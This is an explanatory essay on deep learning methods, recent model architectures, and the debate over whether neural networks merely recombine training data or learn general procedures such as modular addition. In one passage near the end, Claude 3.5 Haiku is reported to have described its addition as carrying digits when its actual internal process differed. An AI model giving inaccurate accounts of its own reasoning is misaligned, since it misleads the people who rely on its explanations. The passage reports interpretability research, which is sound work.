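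DeepSeek trained the specialists behind V4 with a method called group relative policy optimisation, which also works with scores from other sources. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and the two correct attempts score 1 while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt receives (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training uses these numbers in place of the raw scores, so it also makes the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

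The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which helps explain why Williams's 1992 rule did not lead to reasoning models in the 1990s. Pretraining later supplied such a model. Even in 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that reinforcement learning required "far too many trials", and that using deep learning for tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps was still at an early stage.

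### Muon

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It scales each weight's step separately, dividing a running average of the weight's gradients by their recent typical size. Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed an alternative, Muon, in 2024. As *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains, Muon treats a layer's weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the momentum, an accumulation of recent gradients, with approximately the nearest orthogonal matrix, which scales every direction equally.

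A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a momentum matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying this matrix by the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), three times the input, while multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves that input unchanged. An ordinary update would therefore change the layer's response to the first input three times as much as its response to the second.

| Update | Rows of the grid | Strength on (1, 1) | Strength on (1, −1) |
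|---|---|---|---|
| Plain momentum | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| AdamW, first step | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

On its first step, AdamW keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which erases the weaker pattern in this example. Muon gives both patterns equal weight. This may help because a few strong patterns dominate most updates in real networks, and the weak ones can still contain useful information.

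Computing the orthogonal matrix exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it by repeated multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* uses ten rounds. Each of the first eight changes a strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, which raises 0.1 to 0.34 in one round and to 0.99 in the next. With these coefficients, further rounds overshoot and undershoot 1, so the last two rounds use gentler ones that settle there.

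Muon's parts were already known. Momentum was in the 1986 paper, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* notes that numerical analysts have studied this kind of iteration for decades. David Carlson and colleagues equalised gradients in 2015, but without momentum. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues equalised each gradient and then applied momentum, but well-tuned ordinary gradient descent beat their method. Muon applies momentum before equalising. Building either older method exactly as its inventors described it would not produce Muon, so by that test Muon was invented in 2024.

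Moonshot used the Muon optimizer to pretrain Kimi K2, as did Zhipu for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V4, though DeepSeek kept AdamW for some parts of the network. Estimates of the saving range from 10–15% fewer tokens, in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), to about half the compute. Muon's adoption is arguably better evidence than either figure, because researchers had announced many successors to AdamW that no large developer adopted.

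### New designs in the large models of 2026

A standard transformer needs a great deal of memory and computation to store and use its keys and values when the text runs to a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4 reduces both with two kinds of attention layer. One merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry and attends only to the entries that best match the query. The other merges much larger groups and attends to all the merged entries. Both layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed.

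DeepSeek also widened the residual path into several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at each layer. Unrestricted mixing can bring back the exploding signal, since growth of 10% per layer becomes a factor of about 300 over 60 layers, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. It therefore requires each mixing matrix to have no negative entries, and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute the signal but can't enlarge it, and the product of any number of them is another matrix of the same kind. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described newer versions of the compressed attention and the mixing.

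The Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July (Kimi, 2026). It was trained with a variant of the Muon optimiser that optimises each of the model's parallel attention operations separately. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. This is a fast weight programmer with a learned way of forgetting, so a descendant of Schmidhuber's 1991 method now handles attention in most layers of one of the largest open models. The other 24 layers use a form of standard attention over the whole text. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, those layers select up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query.

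K3 also changes the residual path, with a technique called Attention Residuals. Each layer takes a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers instead of adding them up equally, with softmax weights computed for each token. According to Raschka, this gives small but consistent improvements and adds about 4% to the cost of training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the same technique, so the technique has spread beyond Moonshot.

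### Repairs to one method

Defenders of Somers's argument can correctly reply that these techniques all repair a single method. The four fixes are designed to carry backpropagation's signal through more layers, and each step of Muon starts from a gradient that backpropagation has computed. But a trick defined that broadly includes both the toothbrush caption of 2017 and the reasoning models of 2026, so relying on one trick still allows very large advances.

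An alternative to backpropagation would have to train many layers without sending an error signal back through them. Hinton proposed one, the forward-forward algorithm, in 2022, prompted by his long-standing doubt that the brain uses backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that there is no convincing evidence that the cortex passes error derivatives backwards. Hinton's algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The first pass uses real data, such as a picture with its correct label, and the second uses false data, such as the same picture with a wrong label. Each layer has a "goodness", usually the sum of its units' squared outputs, and training adjusts that layer's weights to raise the goodness for real data and lower it for false data.

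*Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the probability that the data are real as the sigmoid of the goodness minus a threshold. A layer with outputs 1, 2 and 0 has a goodness of 5, so with a threshold of 4 the probability is the sigmoid of 1, or 0.73. Each layer still follows a gradient, but only its own. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, instead of one deep network. An early layer therefore gets no information about what the later layers need from it.

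Forward-forward has improved on small images. Hinton's original version classified about 59% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports 91.8% for an improved version. A network of the same design trained with backpropagation still did better, by 2.4 percentage points with ten classes and 5.9 with a hundred. On larger images from 100 ImageNet classes, Chen's method classified 49.4% correctly, against 75.6% for a network that learned its features by backpropagation without labels. That network had a different design, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

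Chen found that forward-forward used 7.9 gigabytes of memory on an 8-gigabyte graphics card, while ordinary backpropagation, working through the images in small batches, used 4.2. Forward-forward should in theory use less, because it doesn't need to keep every layer's outputs for a backward pass. Chen interprets several of the changes that raised forward-forward's scores, such as combining the outputs of many layers in one classifier, as partial substitutes for the signal that backpropagation sends between layers.

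## The case that learned systems only recombine what they have seen

One can accept that residual connections, transformers and Muon were real inventions and still doubt what the resulting networks learn. Somers suspected that the networks of 2017 were mere pattern recognisers, and critics since the 1980s have argued that a system trained on examples is limited by those examples. Their criticisms differ, and an influential early one was that neural networks recombined too little.

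### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that a neural network is the wrong model of the human mind. Their main evidence was that mental abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller who memorises a phrase book lacks this property, because he can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

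They explain this by saying that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase in that order, then anyone who knows the grammar can understand both sentences. If each sentence were a single unit, learning one would help no more with the other than knowing the word "rabbit" helps with "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to thoughts, including those of animals. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

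Linguists had usually argued from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected that argument because people quickly get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity is harder to deny because it only involves short, easy sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that somebody could build a systematic network. They objected that a network could just as easily have a unit for "John as the lover" and no related unit for "John as the loved", so the theory didn't explain why minds are always systematic. If engineers built in reusable parts and rules, they argued, the system of symbols would explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware it ran on.

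Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already tried several times to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *Connectionism and the language of thought* argues that it is a misunderstanding to think networks must be either mere association or mere hardware. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that the Yale linguist Tom McCoy compared the way large language models pick up symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, in which the dots look like nothing much up close but form a pattern from further away.

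Psychologists care whether a network replaces symbols or only implements them. The distinction matters much less in the debate over AI, because a network that learned a working grammar from examples would have the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn described either way. Researchers now call much of that ability compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts.

### Marcus's copying experiment

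Marcus turned the complaint into an experiment with a definite right answer, at least in most people's eyes. A four-digit version appears in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. The training examples are:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Asked what 1111 should give, people answer 1111. A network trained by backpropagation generally answers 1110.

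The original experiment, in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), used ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy them. He then trained it only on the even numbers, which in binary end in 0. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference.

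The cause is in the rule for changing the weights. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit, Marcus gives it as:

weight change = learning rate × error signal × hidden unit's value

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the hidden unit's value is 0.8, and two output units each produce 0.6. The training example is 1110, so the first digit's target is 1 and the last digit's is 0.

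| Output unit | Target | Error signal | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096 | +0.038 |
| Last digit | 0 | −0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144 | −0.058 |

Neither calculation includes the other unit's target or output. The last unit's target is 0 in every example, so training keeps pushing its output towards 0. The other nine units' success at copying has no effect on the weights that feed the last one.

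The input side has a similar problem. The change to a weight leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's value. The last input is always 0, so the weights leaving it keep their random starting values. The output units influence one another indirectly through shared hidden units, but Marcus argues that this isn't enough because the network must still learn the step from the hidden layer to each output separately.

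He doesn't call the network's answer a mistake. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the data gave no reason to expect a 1. People answer 1111 because they assume all the columns follow the same rule, and nothing in this network's design or training provides that assumption.

### How far the copying result reaches

The network could still copy some numbers that were not among its examples. Marcus defines the training space as every input whose feature values all occurred in training. In the four-digit version, 1100 is new but inside this space, because each of its digits has appeared in that position. The number 1111 is outside, because no example had a 1 in the last position. Marcus informally calls generalisation inside the space interpolation and generalisation outside it extrapolation.

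More examples of the same kind don't help. Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", which it read one word at a time, then gave it "a blicket is a". It sometimes continued with "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes produced no clear choice. He argued that training on 999 different words would still not help with the thousandth. The copying network also failed to reverse odd numbers after it was trained on all ten digits and then taught to reverse even numbers.

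However, the result depends on how the network represents its inputs. If one unit holds the whole number as a quantity, a single connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, including those far outside the training range. That network cannot learn anything irregular, such as which telephone number belongs to which name. Marcus therefore rejected the simple claim that networks cannot represent rules.

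Marcus limited his proof to networks in which each connection learns independently, which excludes much of a transformer. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying a word in one place can carry over to another. It would also split "blicket" into smaller tokens that appear many times in other words in its training data. The argument still holds for a token that never occurs in training, but training on trillions of tokens of text leaves few of those. The 1998 proof therefore doesn't settle whether language models generalise beyond their training data, which has to be tested by experiment.

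The human side of the comparison is also less clear than it looks. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of nonsense sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". When the infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, they looked longer towards those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than towards those that followed it. This is good evidence that infants generalise to new sounds. But the infants had already heard months of speech, whereas Marcus's networks started from random weights.

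### What Marcus proposed instead

By 2018 the networks were much larger, but Marcus thought the problem remained. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he cited an image recogniser that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. He wanted to keep deep learning for perception and combine it with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies rules to variables. A rule such as "copy x" works for any value of x, including values that have not come up before.

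His example of a successful hybrid came from Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette at DeepMind. They used the game Fizz-Buzz, in which players count up but replace multiples of 3 with "fizz" and multiples of 5 with "buzz". An ordinary multilayer network failed to learn the rule, but a system that combined backpropagation with explicit variables did far better.

In November 2026 Marcus was writing mostly about money. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) repeats his warning that language models are unreliable, but acknowledges "an argument that things are improving". This complaint is weaker than the one he made in 1998. An unreliable system may get a new case right nine times in ten, whereas his 1998 argument implied that the copying network would keep failing no matter how much it trained on even numbers.

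### Chollet on skill and intelligence

Chollet questions what a high score can establish. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task after training on examples that cover it densely. A spam filter generalises locally when it catches a new message that resembles thousands of others. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks, including situations that the system's developers didn't foresee. A household robot would need broad generalisation to make coffee in any kitchen. In Chollet's view, deep learning had delivered local generalisation, and people had mistaken the resulting skill for intelligence.

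He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, but its core is roughly:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much a task demands beyond what the training cases provide. Prior knowledge includes whatever the designers built in. If two programs reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program that looks up the right answer to every possible question scores zero, because its task involves no generalisation.

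This makes the objection behind Somers's example of 40 million hot dogs precise. It also means that Chollet could call a system with a very wide range of skills unintelligent if it needed too much data to acquire them. To test his idea, he designed ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples.

The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, still reflects the definition in 2026. It plots scores against cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence "isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently". Scores have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the third version of the benchmark using a special test setup.

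Chollet's definition is useful for comparing learners, but less suited to deciding whether an output is original. A system could learn very inefficiently and still produce something nobody had thought of.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known version of the critique comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Much of the paper concerns the energy that large language models use and the prejudices they absorb from web text. The title refers to the argument that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how often they combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the choice of words.

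The argument is that text is only the form of language. Its meaning depends on what speakers intend and on the world they are talking about, and neither is in the text. A system trained only to predict text therefore has nothing to learn meaning from. Its output makes sense to us because we are used to looking for an intention behind words, and we supply one.

Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the point a year earlier with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their conversation, and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks, and the octopus has no useful reply because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

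The octopus argument makes two claims. The philosophical claim is that text alone can't convey meaning. Good performance can't refute this, since defenders can always say that the performance is parroting too. The practical claim, which experiments can test, is that a system trained only on text will fail when it needs to reason about an unfamiliar situation. The octopus is also a poor analogy for many current models, which learn from pictures as well as text, or from automatic checkers that run the programs they write. A failed test provides information about whether a program works, as well as about which words usually follow which.

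### Domingos's formula

Two pieces of mathematics appear to support the critics more directly. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Domingos proved a theorem about how a trained network's output depends on its training examples. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning system that keeps training examples and answers each new question by comparing it with them. The comparison uses a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, and the most similar examples count most. If x is the new input and x₁ to xₘ are the training inputs, Domingos shows that a trained network's output has the form:

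output = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here b is the output before training, and each a depends on how sensitive the loss was to that example during training. The similarity K comes from gradients, which list how fast the output for a given input would change as each weight changes. The dot product of two inputs' gradients gives their similarity at one moment, and K accumulates this over training. Two inputs are similar if changing the weights to adjust the output for one also changes the output for the other.

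A network with one weight shows how this works. Its output is the weight times the input, and the weight starts at 0. The only training example has the input 2 and the target 6. The output changes with the weight at a rate equal to the input, so the similarity between inputs 2 and 5 is 2 × 5 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error, one step of gradient descent raises the weight from 0 to 1.2, and the output for 5 from 0 to 6. Domingos's approach gives the same answer without using the weight, because the learning rate times the shortfall of 6 times the similarity of 10 is also 6.

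Domingos concluded that a network's weights are "a superposition of the training examples". He doubted that deep learning discovers new ways of representing data, and thought the theorem helped explain why networks become unreliable on inputs unlike their training examples.

But the one-weight network shows that this conclusion goes too far. After enough steps, its weight settles at 3, so it turns 1,000 into 3,000. It is still making a weighted comparison with a single example, yet it applies the rule "multiply by three" to an input 500 times larger than any it was trained on. It can do this because its design allows no other kind of rule. Domingos himself notes that the peaks of a wave can have similar gradients, however far apart they are as inputs.

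The theorem's formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine in that its a's and b change with the new input, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) defines a kernel machine as one in which they stay fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence on the input hard to interpret.

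The similarity measure raises a larger problem because it depends on the path the weights took during training. Engineers usually choose an ordinary kernel in advance, but a network learns its kernel. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) notes that practical networks substantially outperform their counterparts with fixed random kernels. If a network learns which inputs to treat as similar, then much of what we would call understanding, or its absence, lies in that similarity measure, and the theorem doesn't restrict what the measure can be.

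Domingos assumed very small training steps. Guo and colleagues, who also regard training as a kind of memory, extend the result to realistic steps and to optimisers such as Adam, a close relative of AdamW, though only for the average output and not for rectified linear units. Courtois and colleagues found that networks extrapolated perfectly in simple cases, but on harder tasks, such as recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on inputs too different from the training examples. Experiments like these can reveal a limit that the formula alone can't, because the formula holds equally for a network that has learned a general rule and one that has stored its answers.

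### Pictures made from patches

A second mathematical result, by Kamb and Ganguli, predicts individual outputs of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. In training, engineers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns in which direction to change each pixel to remove it. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies many small corrections.

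As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, a network that learned this task perfectly would never produce anything new. The ideal correction moves the noisy picture towards each training picture in proportion to the probability that the noisy picture came from it. As the noisy picture gets closer to one training picture, that probability rises and the pull strengthens. The result is an exact copy of a training picture, so any originality must come from imperfect learning.

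Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which compute the correction for each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it and treat every position in the picture alike. They worked out the best corrections possible within those two limits. Treating positions alike would, by itself, only produce shifted copies of training pictures. But when each neighbourhood is corrected separately, one corner can move towards a patch of one training picture while the opposite corner moves towards a patch of another. If a picture had 16 separate patches with ten choices for each, there would be 10¹⁶ possible pictures. Real patches overlap and have to fit together, which rules out many combinations, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of patches.

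Their formula needs the training pictures but no trained network. Starting from the same noise, they compared the formula's pictures with those from trained networks on four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. They measured the match with r², the share of the variation in pixel values that a prediction accounts for. After they calibrated one setting, the size of the neighbourhood at each stage, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network design on each set. The theory also explains why image generators draw people with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, the generators finish each region without information about the rest of the body.

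This is the best evidence for the critics in any of these works, because it predicts particular outputs instead of describing them afterwards. But it covers small networks without attention. For networks with attention, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on the everyday objects. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps form coherent objects from the patches. Large language models rely heavily on attention, so we can't assume that the patch theory applies to them.

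### Three meanings of "only recombines"

The critics' arguments support different claims, and different observations would refute them.

| What "only recombines" could mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Each output stays close to a single training example | A good output that is far from every training example |
| Each output is a new arrangement of stored pieces | A correct output that needs a piece absent from the training data |
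| Each output uses only known concepts and steps | A useful concept or method that can't be built from those in the training data |

Kamb and Ganguli's results refute the claim about single examples, at least for image generators, because many of the generated pictures were far from anything in the training set. Networks do sometimes reproduce a training example, but this doesn't show that all their outputs are copies.

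The same results support the claim about stored pieces for small image networks. For language, the claim means little until someone says how large a piece is. It is true of everything written in English if the pieces are letters, but one sensible sentence that nobody had written before would refute it if the pieces are whole sentences. Marcus's experiment is a good model for a fair test because he specified in advance which piece was missing, a 1 in the last position.

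Even when all the pieces are familiar, arranging them correctly may take a general method. When we add two 50-digit numbers by hand, each column has two digits, with or without a carry, so there are only 200 possible cases, and a schoolchild can learn them all. But knowing the 200 cases isn't enough to get the sum right, because we also have to pass the carry correctly from column to column. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks failed to explain how familiar parts are arranged by rule, so they would have counted a network that learned to add this way as a success.

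The claim about concepts and steps is the hardest to refute. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it arrived at an idea people developed later. Even if it did, a critic could usually describe the idea as a combination of older ones. Mathematicians define complex numbers, for instance, as pairs of ordinary numbers with a special rule for multiplying them. Muon also combined known parts. By that standard, most human research is recombination too, so the claim could be true of AI without distinguishing its work from ours.

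## The case that networks learn general procedures

The best reply to the critics starts from how much space it takes to store individual cases. A table of answers for adding any two numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries, about three million times the number of tokens in DeepSeek-V4's training text, while the method taught in schools fits on a card. A network has a limited number of weights, and much of the text it learns to predict involves sums, arguments and situations that occur only once. If a general rule can predict such text with fewer weights than stored cases would need, training that lowers the loss can arrive at the rule.

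Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. People with thoughts, feelings and ideas wrote the text, so in his view a model can deduce a good deal about them by learning to predict what they write. He added that a good enough model might extrapolate to how somebody wiser than any real person would behave. Hinton has argued in interviews and lectures that packing so much knowledge into a limited number of weights forces a network to find what different facts have in common.

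The argument proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A rule may be simple and still be hard for gradient descent to find, and a rough rule that works on common cases may lower the loss almost as much as an exact one. So researchers have had to examine the internal workings of networks to find out what they learn.

### Grokking

The clearest results come from modular arithmetic, or arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the answer table for one such operation and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input gave no information about the numbers' order.

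In their most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible equations. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half it showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps, and it came close to a perfect score only near a million. They called this late jump grokking. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

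The transformers had about 400,000 weights, enough to memorise a few thousand answers, so lack of space did not force them to find a rule. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the networks needed roughly 25–30% of the table to generalise, and near that level removing one per cent of the data lengthened the delay before they generalised by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappeared. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the steps allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Training therefore does not always find a rule, even a short one.

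### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After roughly 10,000 passes through those pairs, the network began to answer almost perfectly on the pairs it had not been trained on.

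It had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 and 5, the first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, or 2 o'clock. Subtracting 12 takes no separate step, because going past the top of the circle does it automatically.

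The network then gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. With 113 numbers around one circle, however, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles at once. On these, adding 1 moves the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places instead of one. It adds up the five scores, here with equal weights for simplicity:

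| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| One too high | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Eight too high | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

An answer that is eight too high scores nearly as well as the right one on the first circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one place short of a full turn. On the second circle, its score is close to the lowest possible.

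Nanda and colleagues tested this account directly by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did slightly better than the network it described. Erasing the sines and cosines from the layer that computes them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

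*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, shows that this calculation is so economical because a few shared waves can represent the entire addition table, without independent entries. Other kinds of network can learn the same calculation. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a diffusion model learned to draw the sum of two numbers from pictures of them, and the products of sines and cosines appeared inside it. The patches that Kamb and Ganguli described could supply the strokes of the answer but could not determine which number to draw.

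These networks had learned more than a store of 3,830 answers, which would not have given them the answers to the other 8,939 pairs. But their training included every number, whereas the training in Marcus's experiment never included a final 1. Each number came first in about 34 of the training pairs, and the networks have no input for a number they never saw. They had learned a general way of combining numbers they had already seen.

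### Why the rule replaced the table

Test accuracy jumps in grokking, but the change inside the network is gradual. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network's performance depended on the five frequencies at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, the circle mechanism grew but had almost no effect on test accuracy, because the memorised answers interfered with it. Over the next few thousand passes, those answers faded and test accuracy rose sharply.

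Weight decay drove the change by constantly shrinking the weights, which makes a solution with many large weights hard to maintain. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. The network in Power's million-step run grokked without weight decay, so the pressure can come from elsewhere, possibly from the randomness of training on small batches.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues that turns the argument about resources into a testable prediction. Memorising takes more of a network's resources with each additional example, while the rule takes the same amount however many examples it covers. If the rule took as much as storing 2,000 answers, training would favour memorising for 1,000 examples and the rule for 3,000. So a network that has learned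 the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tried this, and the network went back to memorising.

The delay is less important than it first seemed, and it does not reflect a moment of sudden insight. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no hidden layers. They suggest that it can occur in any model where the search for a solution balances error against complexity.

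### How language models add

Training a network only on addition strongly favors an exact method. Sums are a tiny part of the text a language model trains on, so a less exact method may be good enough.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for accurate answers.

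Most of those units responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depended on whether the first number was even, or on the range it fell in. No single unit identifies 158, but their effects add up. If a second unit raised the scores of answers ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and a few more rules would single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important units this way, and named the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

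On the sums that the model got wrong, the applicable rules contributed less in total to the correct answer than they did on the sums it got right. A shortage of rules did not cause the mechanism's mistakes, because slightly more rules applied to the sums it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Nanda's network is similar in that it also adds up several clues, none of them decisive alone, but its five clues combine to give the right answer for every pair, whereas Llama's do so only most of the time. The test conditions also made a robust algorithm less likely. The models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they could not work digit by digit, and they had to answer without writing out any steps. The newest of them dates from 2024.

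Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at about 92, while the other used only the last digits and the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which did not match the process they had found.

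The model also used the memorised fact outside written sums. The internal feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995, although nothing in the citation looks like a sum. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

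This is good evidence of a reusable procedure, though it comes from a few hand-picked cases. It also shows that storing and generalising can be parts of the same method, as they are when we add long numbers by hand.

No single account yet covers all these findings. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find rules of thumb while others find more orderly pathways that handle separate digits, and it describes how language models do arithmetic as an open question.

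### Which documents lie behind an answer

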